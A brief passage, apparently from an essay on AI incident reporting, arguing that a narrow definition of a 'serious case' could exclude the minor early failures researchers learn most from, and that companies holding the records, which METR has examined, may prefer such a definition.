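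That would avoid much of the disagreement about order, but leave a smaller, more practical one over the definition of a "serious case". A narrow definition could exclude the early, minor failures from which researchers would learn most. METR has more experience than most of looking for such failures in several companies' records, but the companies hold those records and would have good commercial reasons to prefer the narrow definition.
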